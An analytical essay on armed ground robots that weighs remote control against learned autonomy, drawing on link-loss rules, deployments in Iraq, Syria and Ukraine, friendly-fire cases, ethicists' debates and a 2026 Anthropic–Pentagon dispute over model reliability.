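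Robert Testa, who led the work at Picatinny, said people start to notice delay at around 250 milliseconds. Their performance can suffer at shorter delays. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware (1993) had people point at targets on a computer screen while the pointer lagged behind their hand. With a lag of 225 milliseconds, they took 64% longer than with almost none, and their error rate more than tripled. The lag slowed them more when the target was small or far from the starting point. Aiming a gun through a camera differs from using a pointer, so the exact figures may not apply. But the experiment suggests that an operator could aim noticeably worse even when the robot meets the Army's target for delay.

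A varying delay is probably harder to handle than a steady one, because the operator can't learn how far ahead to aim. A frozen picture can be even worse, since an empty road looks the same whether the video is live or ten seconds old. A running clock in the corner of the picture would help, provided the robot adds it before sending the video.

Delay also limits where the operator can sit. *Pandora's Box*, a 2010 paper by Lieutenant Colonel Lisa Shay for the US Naval War College, points out that a signal between continents may travel through a satellite 22,300 miles above the Earth. The trip up and down takes about a quarter of a second at the speed of light. The video needs one such trip and the operator's command needs another, so even if the operator decides instantly, the robot responds half a second late. At three feet per second, it covers 18 inches in that time. In a tunnel, that may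 be enough to hit a bomb around a corner. The pilot of a large drone can work with the same delay because a mountain is visible from far away.

Communication between people adds delay when the operator sits apart from the soldiers near the robot and relies on them to describe what they see. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Man-Wearable Control Units for Military Robotics* compares this to a children's game in which a message changes as it passes between players, and recommends giving the controls to a soldier in the team. Its author worked for a company that sold wearable computers, and he gives no measurements, but the problem he describes is real. His solution also puts the operator back in danger, which remote control was supposed to avoid.

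### What the robot should do when the link is lost

As Testa summed up his team's rule, a system that loses its link stops what it is doing and doesn't start anything new. This works well for a gun but is less complete for a vehicle, because standing still can also be dangerous. The table shows four possible rules tested against the Department of Defense's list of mishaps.

| Rule | What the tracked robot does | Less likely | More likely |
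|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | It brakes and cuts the power to its motors and gun | Abnormal movement, inadvertent firing | Loss of the vehicle, collision with traffic behind it |
| Hold | It stays in place with everything powered, ready to resume | Abnormal movement | Loss of the vehicle, inadvertent firing |
| Return | It drives back along its recorded route with the gun unpowered | Loss of the vehicle, inadvertent firing | Collision, injury to people who have moved onto the route |
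| Continue | It carries on with its mission | Loss of the vehicle through standing still | Collision and, if the gun has power, firing on unintended targets |

Any collision or wrongful shot may also injure people and damage equipment, so those mishaps follow from the ones in the table.

The best rule depends partly on how long the link is down. A robot moving at 5 metres per second covers 300 metres in one minute without an operator. Designers can therefore combine the rules, so that the robot stops at once, waits a minute for the link to recover, and drives back if it doesn't. According to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019), small uncrewed aircraft switch automatically to circling or flying home when communications fail. Most aircraft can't stop in the air, so they circle instead.

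The robot's movement and its weapon can follow different rules because driving errors and firing errors have different consequences. A program that drives the robot home can brake whenever the situation is uncertain, and somebody can usually fetch a robot that has stopped in the wrong place, but a shot can't be undone. Cutting the power also makes the gun safe almost immediately, whereas the vehicle may be unable to reach a safe state.

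Testa described a robot that keeps driving beyond radio range as unacceptable under Directive 3000.09, because nobody would then control the weapon. This reading seems stricter than necessary. The directive doesn't require a person at the controls throughout, and a robot that drives on by itself doesn't engage anyone if its gun has no power.

The two rules must still be compatible. A robot that drives home with its barrel pointing forward will arrive with the gun pointing at its own troops. It should therefore turn the barrel away before it sets off, and the crew should still treat the gun as loaded.

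### When a silent gun is the danger

Cutting the gun's power protects people near the robot, but it may leave the soldiers who rely on the gun undefended. Testa warned that a soldier under attack can't have the weapon repeatedly stopping because of lost messages. His branch concentrated on how a weapon behaves when a cable breaks or messages are lost, and left encryption and protection against jamming to others.

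A rule that disarms a robot's gun whenever its radio link fails gives the enemy a way to disarm it. Suppose the link works 98% of the time. If the outages were random, the gun would be unable to fire in about 2% of attacks. But an enemy who can jam the radio will do so just before attacking, so the gun could be disarmed in nearly every attack, even with 98% uptime in the maintenance log. Commanders can allow for this by never leaving a position to the robot alone, but the robot can then replace fewer soldiers.

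The enemy may also capture a stopped robot. *Gun-toting robots*, a note in the magazine National Defense, joked that a child with a baseball bat could defeat the American SWORDS robot. Whoever captures a robot gets a machine gun, its ammunition, a working radio and perhaps a record of where the robot's owners have been. Designers could have the robot erase its data after an hour without contact. They could also have it destroy itself, but then it might explode beside the crew sent to recover it.

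### SWORDS in Iraq

SWORDS was a Talon, a small bomb-disposal robot, fitted with an M249 light machine gun. Foster-Miller developed it with engineers at Picatinny. The company's patented firing chain puts the gun into a safe state when either of two links fails.

Dean and Zecca (2006), in *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)*, presented the test results before the robot went to war. Dean managed the programme at Foster-Miller and Zecca was the Army's project officer, so neither was independent. Two robots ran for 584 and 527 hours, against a requirement of 300, and the design passed tests of heat, cold, sand and vibration. Electromagnetic interference caused several problems during testing, including loss of video, though the testers found no danger. Operators had trouble aligning the sights and finding and tracking targets until they received more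 training. They also had no way to measure the distance to a target.

At the request of the Army's engineers, Foster-Miller made three changes:

- The gun could no longer fire while the robot was moving, because the mount was not stabilised.
- The operator received a warning when communications got worse, and had to arm and fire the gun in the correct order.
- A kill switch could shut the robot down beyond its normal operating range.

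In their briefing, Dean and Zecca gave the range of SWORDS as 400 to 800 metres with a clear line of sight between operator and robot, and 100 to 200 metres without one. The Army had asked for 1,000 metres. Yet shortly before the deployment, Magnuson reported in *First armed ground robot readied for deployment* that SWORDS would work about a mile from its operator. That is about twice the longest range in the briefing, and eight times the longest range without a clear line of sight.

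Three armed robots reached Iraq in June 2007. The Army put them in fixed positions behind sandbags instead of letting them patrol. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* quotes a Foster-Miller vice president who asked why the Army didn't just put the gun on a tripod.

In the same article, Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground combat systems, said the turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". He thought one serious accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) presented his remarks as a story of robot rebellion and reported that the Army had retired the machines from combat.

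Corrections followed within days. According to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*, Foster-Miller said there had been only three uncommanded movements. A loose wire caused the first, and a broken solder joint caused the second. In the third, a motor burned out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. All three happened before the robot passed its safety certification, and the company had since added double soldering and backup circuits. Fahey confirmed that the robots were still in Iraq.

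The corrections show that the robots did not turn on their own side and that the Army had not withdrawn them, but not which part moved, or when. Fahey spoke of the turret. Matt England, an Army officer who had opposed the deployment, described uncontrolled movements of the weapon in AFCEA's *Armed Ground Robots Prepare for Action*. Almost a decade later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the chassis had moved during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment. These accounts may describe different incidents, since a burnt-out motor would move the chassis and a wiring fault could move the turret. Foster-Miller had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its list is more specific than anything from the Army, which according to Shay never fully explained what happened.

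None of the causes that Foster-Miller named involved jamming, delay or a lost link. A remote-controlled robot can therefore move unexpectedly even without software that makes its own decisions. The sandbags could stop the chassis from moving but not a turret from turning. England also blamed poor training and said that "nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot". Since the robots apparently never fired in combat, the deployment provides almost no evidence about how often the gun would have fired by mistake. The Army wanted 80 more robots but never bought any.

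### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 is about the size of a small tank and carries a 30 mm cannon, machine guns and missiles. Its designers intended an operator to control it from up to three kilometres away. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, reported the results of its trial in Syria at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) gives the fullest account of the trial in English.

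Among low buildings, operators could control the robot reliably only from 300 to 500 metres, instead of the intended three kilometres. That put them within range of an ordinary machine gun. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The sights could identify targets only up to two kilometres away, so a better radio alone would not have made the three kilometres useful for fighting. The robot could fire only while standing still. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* adds that the cannon was slow to fire six times and failed completely once. According to btvtinfo (2019), a blog with a partial English version of the findings, operators also had low-resolution, single-colour screens.

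The 19 losses of control add up to at most 197 minutes, of which the two long ones account for up to 180. A robot that waited a minute before driving home would have stayed where it was during all the short losses. But none of these accounts gives the total hours of operation, so nobody can calculate from them how often an operator should expect to lose control. Task & Purpose, a military news site, points out that it is also unclear what "loss of control" means. It could mean that the robot stood behind a wall for 90 minutes, at risk of capture, or that it kept moving for that long and endangered everyone around it.

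These accounts don't blame the losses on jamming either. Buildings alone may explain the short range. Shay notes that concrete, stone and steel severely weaken the kind of radio signal ground robots use, and in 2010 she put the practical limit in towns at a few dozen yards.

An unnamed source in the Russian arms industry gave a different account, telling Jane's that the robot had shown "high performance" in Syria, according to C4Defence's *Russia's Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018). The same source said that engineers were working on its range, response time and data bandwidth, which fits Anisimov's criticism better than the praise. Defence Blog's *BAE Systems criticizes Russia's modern unmanned ground vehicle* reports that the British arms company noted delays after fire commands, but BAE is not neutral, since it makes armoured vehicles itself.

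Anisimov's report is probably the best evidence, because he worked for the ministry that would use the robot and had no obvious reason to make it look bad. But Bendett qualifies his own assessment with "if true", and SOFREP, another military news site, questioned whether the Uran-9 had seen combat in Syria, since observers had heard nothing about it. Anisimov may have been describing tests in a war zone more than battles. He concluded that it would take another 10 to 15 years before such robots could fight effectively, and recommended using them with other units against fixed, well-defended positions.

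### Ground robots in Ukraine

Armed ground robots are now much more common than Anisimov's forecast suggested. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces carried out more than 7,000 missions with ground robots in one month, though many of these delivered supplies. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports this claim, along with claims that one robot with a machine gun held a position for about 45 days and that three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026. Russia uses at least 20 types of ground robot in the war, according to a Ukrainian analysis cited in Khomenko's *Russia Floods Front Lines in Ukraine With 20+ Types of Ground Robots*.

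Most of these figures come from officials, brigades and manufacturers with reasons to advertise success. But a Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions the robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. If each robot had an independent one-in-five chance of arriving, a commander would have to send 11 to be 90% sure that at least one would. Even 11 might not be enough, because the same mud or enemy drone crew could stop them all.

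The officer blamed Russian drones and rough terrain, and did not mention jamming. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) also puts terrain first among the obstacles, because most ground robots have wheels or tracks and can't climb, jump or wade as soldiers do. Better onboard software would help a robot that has lost its link, but wouldn't help it cross rubble.

Communications are still a major weakness. Ukrainian crews use the satellite network Starlink, but according to the Lowy Institute they also need backup radios, airborne relays and ways to cope when the signal drops. Starlink's satellites fly at about 550 kilometres, much lower than the ones Shay described, so a signal takes only about 4 milliseconds to travel up and down, though equipment on the ground adds to the delay. This has made satellite control more practical for ground robots, as long as the connection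 holds.

Another solution is to replace the radio link with a cable. Both sides in Ukraine fly small attack drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, and radio jamming has no effect on the light inside it. Bomb-disposal robots have long used cables, and Testa's team was already working on a fibre link for remote weapons in 2014. A fibre 20 kilometres long delays the signal by only about 0.1 milliseconds. But it can snag on trees and rubble or break under a vehicle, and a ground robot that turns back may drive over its own line. The robot therefore still needs a rule for what to do when it loses the link.

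Developers are also moving some decisions onto the machines. Ukrainian firms are working on ground robots that navigate on their own. One of them, DevDroid, has added software that helps operators detect people at longer range, though the operator still decides whether to shoot. With some flying attack drones, the pilot marks a target and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if the radio fails. Under the American directive this would still be semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the target. But once the radio fails, the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian appears.

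### How interference pushes decisions onto the robot

If an enemy cuts the link to an armed robot, every task that depends on the operator stops. Such interference is the main practical reason for letting the robot decide more, even where people would prefer to make the decisions themselves. The table shows what an army gains and risks at each step.

| What the robot may do without a link | What interference still prevents | Main added risk |
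|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole mission | The enemy captures the robot, or soldiers lose its protection |
| Drive home | The rest of the mission | The robot hits somebody on the way |
| Attack a target the operator has already marked | Attacks on new targets | The software switches to another vehicle, and nobody can cancel the shot |
| Choose new targets | Supervision of the robot | The software chooses a civilian vehicle, and nobody can step in |

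An army can cope with unreliable links without automating every function. A gun on a fixed mount can use a buried cable, and a robot can drive home by following written rules, without any learned component. The pressure to let software choose targets is strongest for mobile robots that are far from their operators and close to the enemy, where the link is weak.

By 2014, Testa said, his engineers could readily have made existing remote weapons aim and fire on their own, but the sensors and processors of the time gave "little or no assurance" about what the weapons would hit. Recognition software has become much better since then, but testers still have to find out how often it is wrong.

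Anisimov's list of problems after Syria included short communication range, a low level of autonomy and difficulty telling friend from foe. A robot that chose its own targets would depend less on the radio, but its ability to identify them correctly would matter more.

Without the link, the operator also cannot correct the software. A robot that selects targets under supervision becomes unsupervised as soon as its messages stop, so the directive's distinction between supervised and unsupervised robots no longer holds. If an army allows its robots to choose targets only after they lose contact, the enemy gains some influence over when they start, and could trigger the change while the road is full of civilian traffic.

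## The argument that remote control is safer than learned autonomy

Jamming gives an army a reason to let its robots choose their own targets. The case for keeping remote control anyway has four premises:

1. A robot should carry a weapon only if evidence limits both how often it fires without a decision and how often it fires on the wrong target.
2. Under remote control, the machine's share of the work is to fire only when told, and engineers can specify and verify that. At present they can't do the same for a learned choice of target.
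3. The distant operator chooses targets no worse than the learned system would.
4. When the link fails, a silent weapon does less harm than one that goes on choosing targets.

If all four premises are true, remote control is safer than learned autonomy for the same robot on the same mission. The premise about operators matters most, because without it we can conclude only that a remote-controlled robot is easier to check. It could still kill more people than one with learned autonomy.

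### A standard that operators may not meet either

Few people would arm a robot with no idea how often it will shoot the wrong person. But a strict demand for evidence rules out remote control as well as learned autonomy, because testing operators would take about 300,000 encounters, the same as testing software. If neither kind of robot may be armed, the demand is no reason to prefer one over the other.

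A defender of the argument can require only that the robot be no more dangerous than whatever it replaces. Under remote control, a person still makes the choice, so commanders can draw on their long experience with soldiers. This comparative standard seems the better version of the premise, but with it the argument holds only until a learned system has a good enough safety record.

Governments may also drop any standard when they are losing a war. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, recalls that in 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. Sharkey, a British roboticist who wants a ban on robots that choose targets to kill, expects states to deploy such robots in much less desperate circumstances. If he is right, armies should settle the standard in peacetime.

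### Whether the error disappears or moves to a person

Engineers can test every combination of inputs to the tracked robot's firing logic, but they have no written specification of which pictures show a lawful target. The second premise is therefore true, but remote control gives the same task to a person, who has no written specification either.

Suppose the robot only just meets both limits in the example requirement. It fires without a decision in one mission in a million, and its operator fires on a civilian vehicle in one encounter in 100,000. With ten civilian vehicles per mission, the operator does so in about one mission in 10,000. Wrong choices of target therefore account for about 99% of wrongful shots, and verification addresses only the other 1%, which are fired without a decision.

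Besides firing on command, the machine has to show the operator what is in front of the gun. If video compression turns a stretcher into a grey smear, the operator may shoot at the people carrying it, even though the gun responds correctly to every command. If a trained classifier labels a farm truck "rocket launcher" on the video, a learned component is again influencing the choice of target. The premise is fully true only of a robot that shows its operator clear video with no added labels.

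Shifting a judgement from the robot to a human operator can still reduce errors, because the operator has more information than the image alone and different operators won't all make the same mistake.

A court can also put an operator on trial. Sharkey gives this great weight, because after a wrongful attack by an autonomous robot the blame could fall on the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer, and any of them could claim that somebody had tampered with the robot. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom he quotes, reply that insisting on individual criminal liability might block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Accountability probably does most to prevent recklessness and deliberate crimes, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes, because an operator who sincerely but wrongly believes he sees a rocket launcher has no reason to fear a trial.

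### How well operators judge and supervise

Remote operators often struggle to understand where their robot is and what surrounds it. In *Moonlight in Miami*, Jennifer Burke, Robin Murphy and colleagues (2004) studied rescue workers who used remote-controlled robots in a 16-hour disaster drill. The operators spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than driving it. They had trouble relating the camera's view to their understanding of the site, and made up for this by talking to teammates there. An operator two kilometres from the tracked robot may have no teammate who can see the road.

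Software meant to help the operator can also lead to mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer that pointed out problems and recommended actions, and was usually right. When the computer did not point out a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

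People check an automatic system less when they have other work to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had participants steer and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine. Participants caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. People whose only job was to monitor the engine caught nearly all of them.

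These experiments measured reactions to engine faults, so the percentages may not apply to decisions about targets, but they can illustrate the effect of a careless operator. If a classifier labels ten of every 10,000 civilian vehicles as military, software with permission to fire would shoot at all ten. An operator who accepts about two-thirds of the wrong labels would shoot at six or seven, so even poor supervision prevents some wrongful attacks. The advantage disappears if the operator also shoots at three or four civilian vehicles that the software would have left alone.

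Evidence from war is harder to interpret. In 2013 Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, reported that in a year of classified data from the war in Afghanistan, strikes by remotely piloted aircraft were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. Outsiders can't check the figure, and the two kinds of aircraft may have attacked different kinds of target. The finding is a good reason to doubt that distance alone makes people choose more carefully, but it isn't evidence that learned software would have chosen better.

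Witnesses raised the same concern at a congressional hearing in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can run at different levels of automation. It shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

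On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Patriot's software, which followed written rules, had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found the criteria for that class too broad. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air traffic. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to trust the system.

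On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), headquarters ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that 60 Patriot units and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft had created millions of opportunities for a mistake, so even a very rare fault could be expected to kill somebody.

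The Tornado case counts against the premise about operators, because a person approved the software's mistake. The F/A-18 case supports remote control, since a weapon that needed a person's command for each shot would probably not have fired. Neither case tests the argument directly, because Patriot's rules were handwritten and its crews were nearby.

Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that Patriot's operators were close enough to disable the system, whereas a faulty weapon out of reach could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition. A software stop command would work only if the communications link was working and the weapon still responded.

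### The Kabul strike of 2021

On 29 August 2021 a US Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, fired a missile at a white car in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had intelligence that attackers from the Islamic State group would use a similar car, and had followed this one for about eight hours.

The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, investigated the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He did find mistakes in carrying it out, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new facts as support for what one already believes). The video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, but Said thought a viewer who wasn't looking for a child would easily miss one.

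The people watching eight hours of video did not correct the mistake, because they interpreted an aid worker's ordinary errands as the behaviour they expected to see. A trained detector might have picked up the child, but it probably wouldn't have corrected the main error, because everybody had correctly identified a white car and misjudged what its driver was doing.

Said recommended giving someone the job of challenging the team's assumptions before a strike. Remote control makes this easier because several people can watch the same video from different places. But challenging assumptions takes time, and there may not be enough if the robot is under attack.

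### Arkin's case for machines and Sharkey's reply

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. He adds that it has no fear or anger and can combine information from many sensors faster than a person.

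An autonomous robot can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore whatever doesn't fit their expectations. Arkin's example is the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

Arkin also cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, and only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that people should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. The survey is strong evidence that some soldiers behave badly, but it applies less to remote operators, who are not under fire or face to face with civilians, and whose video a commander can review. Operators also share the robot's first advantage, because shooting at the robot cannot hurt them.

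Sharkey's reply begins with Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin proposed software that would stop a robot from making unlawful attacks, including a number that represents guilt. The number rises after each violation, which the machine relies on people to report. Once it passes a set maximum, the set of permitted lethal actions becomes empty:

if *V*<sub>guilt</sub> > Max<sub>guilt</sub>, then *P*<sub>l-ethical</sub> = ∅

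Sharkey compares the software's "guilt" to a thermostat and suggests the plainer name "weapons disabler". He is right that the word "guilt" makes the software sound more sophisticated than it is. The device still has some merit, since a gun that disarms after a certain number of mistakes will make fewer of them, but it acts only after somebody has been harmed and somebody else has noticed.

According to Sharkey, robots lack three things they would need to tell civilians from fighters:

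- sensors that reveal much more than that something is human
- a definition of "civilian" precise enough to program, since the law mostly defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant
- common sense about what is happening in a battle

He also distinguishes two questions about proportionality, the legal requirement that civilian harm not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The easier question is how to reduce the damage from an attack, and software can already help with that. For example, a different bomb near a school might kill 50 children instead of 200. The harder question is whether to attack near the school at all, which he would leave to a commander.

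Sharkey's first two points are weaker now than they were in 2012. Trained detectors recognise much more than a human outline, and they learn from examples, without a programmed definition. But learning from examples is also why engineers can't verify them. His point about common sense remains stronger. Newer AI models can describe a scene and reason about it in words, but that doesn't show how often they would judge a driver's intentions correctly.

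Arkin and Sharkey disagree less about present weapons than about future ones. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they could perform better than people. Sharkey wants a permanent ban, and would spend the money on training and monitoring soldiers. The premise about operators compares them with today's learned systems, so Arkin's hopes for later systems don't refute it, but they are a reason to repeat the comparison as the software improves.

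### Cummings and the case for certification

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, trusts people less as the last safeguard. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that those who demand "meaningful human control" overlook how badly people decide under time pressure and with uncertain information. She prefers "meaningful human certification", in which people use rigorous, objective tests to establish beforehand that a weapon performs better than a person would in similar circumstances. The tests should also cover its resistance to cyberattack. She has long criticised computer vision as brittle, so the tests she proposes would be hard to pass.

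The Tornado case fits her argument well. The crew's approval added little protection, and better classification rules might have saved both airmen. Her proposal is much harder to apply to the tracked robot, because demonstrating a rate of one in 100,000 takes so many trials and a certificate from one road may not hold on another.

However, comparing the classifier with human operators can be more practical than testing it against an absolute limit. Testers could show both the same recorded scenes, including some with vehicles that are hard to identify. If operators wrongly chose to fire in 5% of the difficult scenes, a few hundred well-chosen scenes might be enough to show whether the classifier did better. This would also be the most direct test of the premise about operators. The operators would need the same maps, radio reports and time that they have on a mission, and the result would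 apply only to scenes like those in the test.

An army could use both remote control and certification. It could certify the operator, the display and the software together, and refuse the certificate if operators approved too many wrong labels.

### Whether frontier models are reliable enough

In 2026 Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about the reliability of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Unlike these models, the tracked robot's classifier does one narrow task, but a developer could try to use either to select targets.

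In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that such systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He didn't reject these weapons permanently, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

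In an email the month before, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) summarises the record that includes this email. Anthropic knows its model Claude better than outsiders do, and it risked an agreement worth up to $200 million by taking this position. But it also has a reputation for caution to maintain, and Amodei's public statement contains no error rates that anyone could check.

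The Pentagon answered mostly with arguments about authority. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons.

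None of these answers is a claim that frontier models are ready to choose targets, and the other suppliers' silence isn't evidence that they are. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In a memo of 2 March, Michael did argue that Claude was unreliable, but for a different reason. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war, that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the military would be operating a "black box". Judge Rita Lin rejected this reasoning on 27 August. Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself and that Anthropic can't access it. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also test each new model before the military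 uses it.

In the case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other black-box model, so if opacity is a reason for caution, it applies to every frontier model the Pentagon might put in a weapon. The tests compare a model's responses to realistic prompts with earlier results and with people's answers. They may work well for a model that summarises intelligence reports, but establishing a rate of one wrongful engagement in 100,000 would take far more evidence.

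But in the latest ruling, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate supply-chain designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The law behind the designation covers technology whose function somebody may manipulate. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority applied the law to Anthropic because the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, regardless of its motives for doing so. The majority also accepted that the restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

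The Pentagon and Anthropic meant different things by "reliable". To the Pentagon, a reliable model carries out any lawful order. Anthropic was concerned about whether the model would make dangerous mistakes while following orders. A perfectly obedient model could still shoot at water tankers by mistake, and neither court decided how often that would happen.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). The ruling is unlikely to supply the missing error rates, whatever the court decides.

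### A town and a ship

The fourth premise is that a weapon that loses its link does less harm if it stops firing than if it continues. This is most convincing for an attack on a town, because if the tracked robot continued, it would choose targets among civilians and nobody could correct it. If it stopped, its army might lose the robot or have to attack later.

Defending a ship is very different. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at a height of five metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in about a minute and a half. A gun with a range of two kilometres has less than seven seconds to hit it. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles struck the US frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The ship had an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, but the crew had left it on standby.

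The table compares ten minutes without a human decision in the two cases. The figures are invented.

| | Robot attacking in a town | Gun defending a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian or friendly objects it meets | 40 vehicles | 0.1 aircraft |
| Share it wrongly fires on | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths per wrongful engagement | 3 | 2 |
| **Expected deaths if it keeps choosing targets** | **0.012** | **0.002** |
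| Chance of an attack that it could stop | 0 | 5% |
| Lives it would save in that attack | 0 | 10 |
| **Expected deaths if it is silent** | **0** | **0.5** |

The ship's gun should keep firing even though its software makes a hundred times as many mistakes per object, because a warship has so little near it that the gun could hit by accident. According to Defense One, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with supervised autonomous modes.

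A defender of remote control can accept all this and limit the premise to weapons used among civilians. The ship's gun has its crew on board, so it doesn't depend on a radio link to a distant operator, and it can follow written rules instead of using a learned component.

The choice is harder for a robot that guards soldiers in a town. Suppose it meets the same 40 vehicles while its link is down, but there is also a 20% chance of an attack in which it could save one soldier's life by firing. Holding fire would then lose 0.2 lives on average, far more than the 0.012 lost if the software keeps choosing targets. Holding fire becomes the safer option if the software wrongly fires on more than one vehicle in 600. Nobody could be confident of staying below that rate on a road full of refugees, and the enemy may choose when to jam the link. The laws of war also don't let a commander simply trade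 civilians' lives for soldiers'. It is probably safest to avoid making soldiers depend on one robot with one radio.

Supervised systems need protection against runaway errors too. Defense One compares them to the stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trades interacted and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. Regulators then introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading after a sudden fall. Similarly, a weapon could be required to stop after a few shots until somebody on the ship allowed it to continue.

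### One operator and many robots

Remote control normally takes at least one operator per robot. An army short of soldiers will want each operator to control more than one. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, raised this problem when Inverse (2016) asked him about remote-controlled tanks. He wanted to know how many tanks each person would supervise, what information they would have, and how well they could understand the situation from far away.

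Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested a related task in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight to new targets while doing other work. With 16 missiles, they performed significantly worse on three measures and understood the situation less well. The results suggested that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

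Suppose each tracked robot drives itself and needs its operator for 30 seconds in every five minutes. One robot keeps the operator busy 10% of the time, so seven robots would reach the 70% limit. But calls for attention overlap. If they come at random, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the other six robots needs the operator when a robot calls:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

In an attack, all seven may call at once, and the last will wait three minutes. The missile task was also easier in one respect, because operators could redirect a missile without steering it or interpreting live video of a street.

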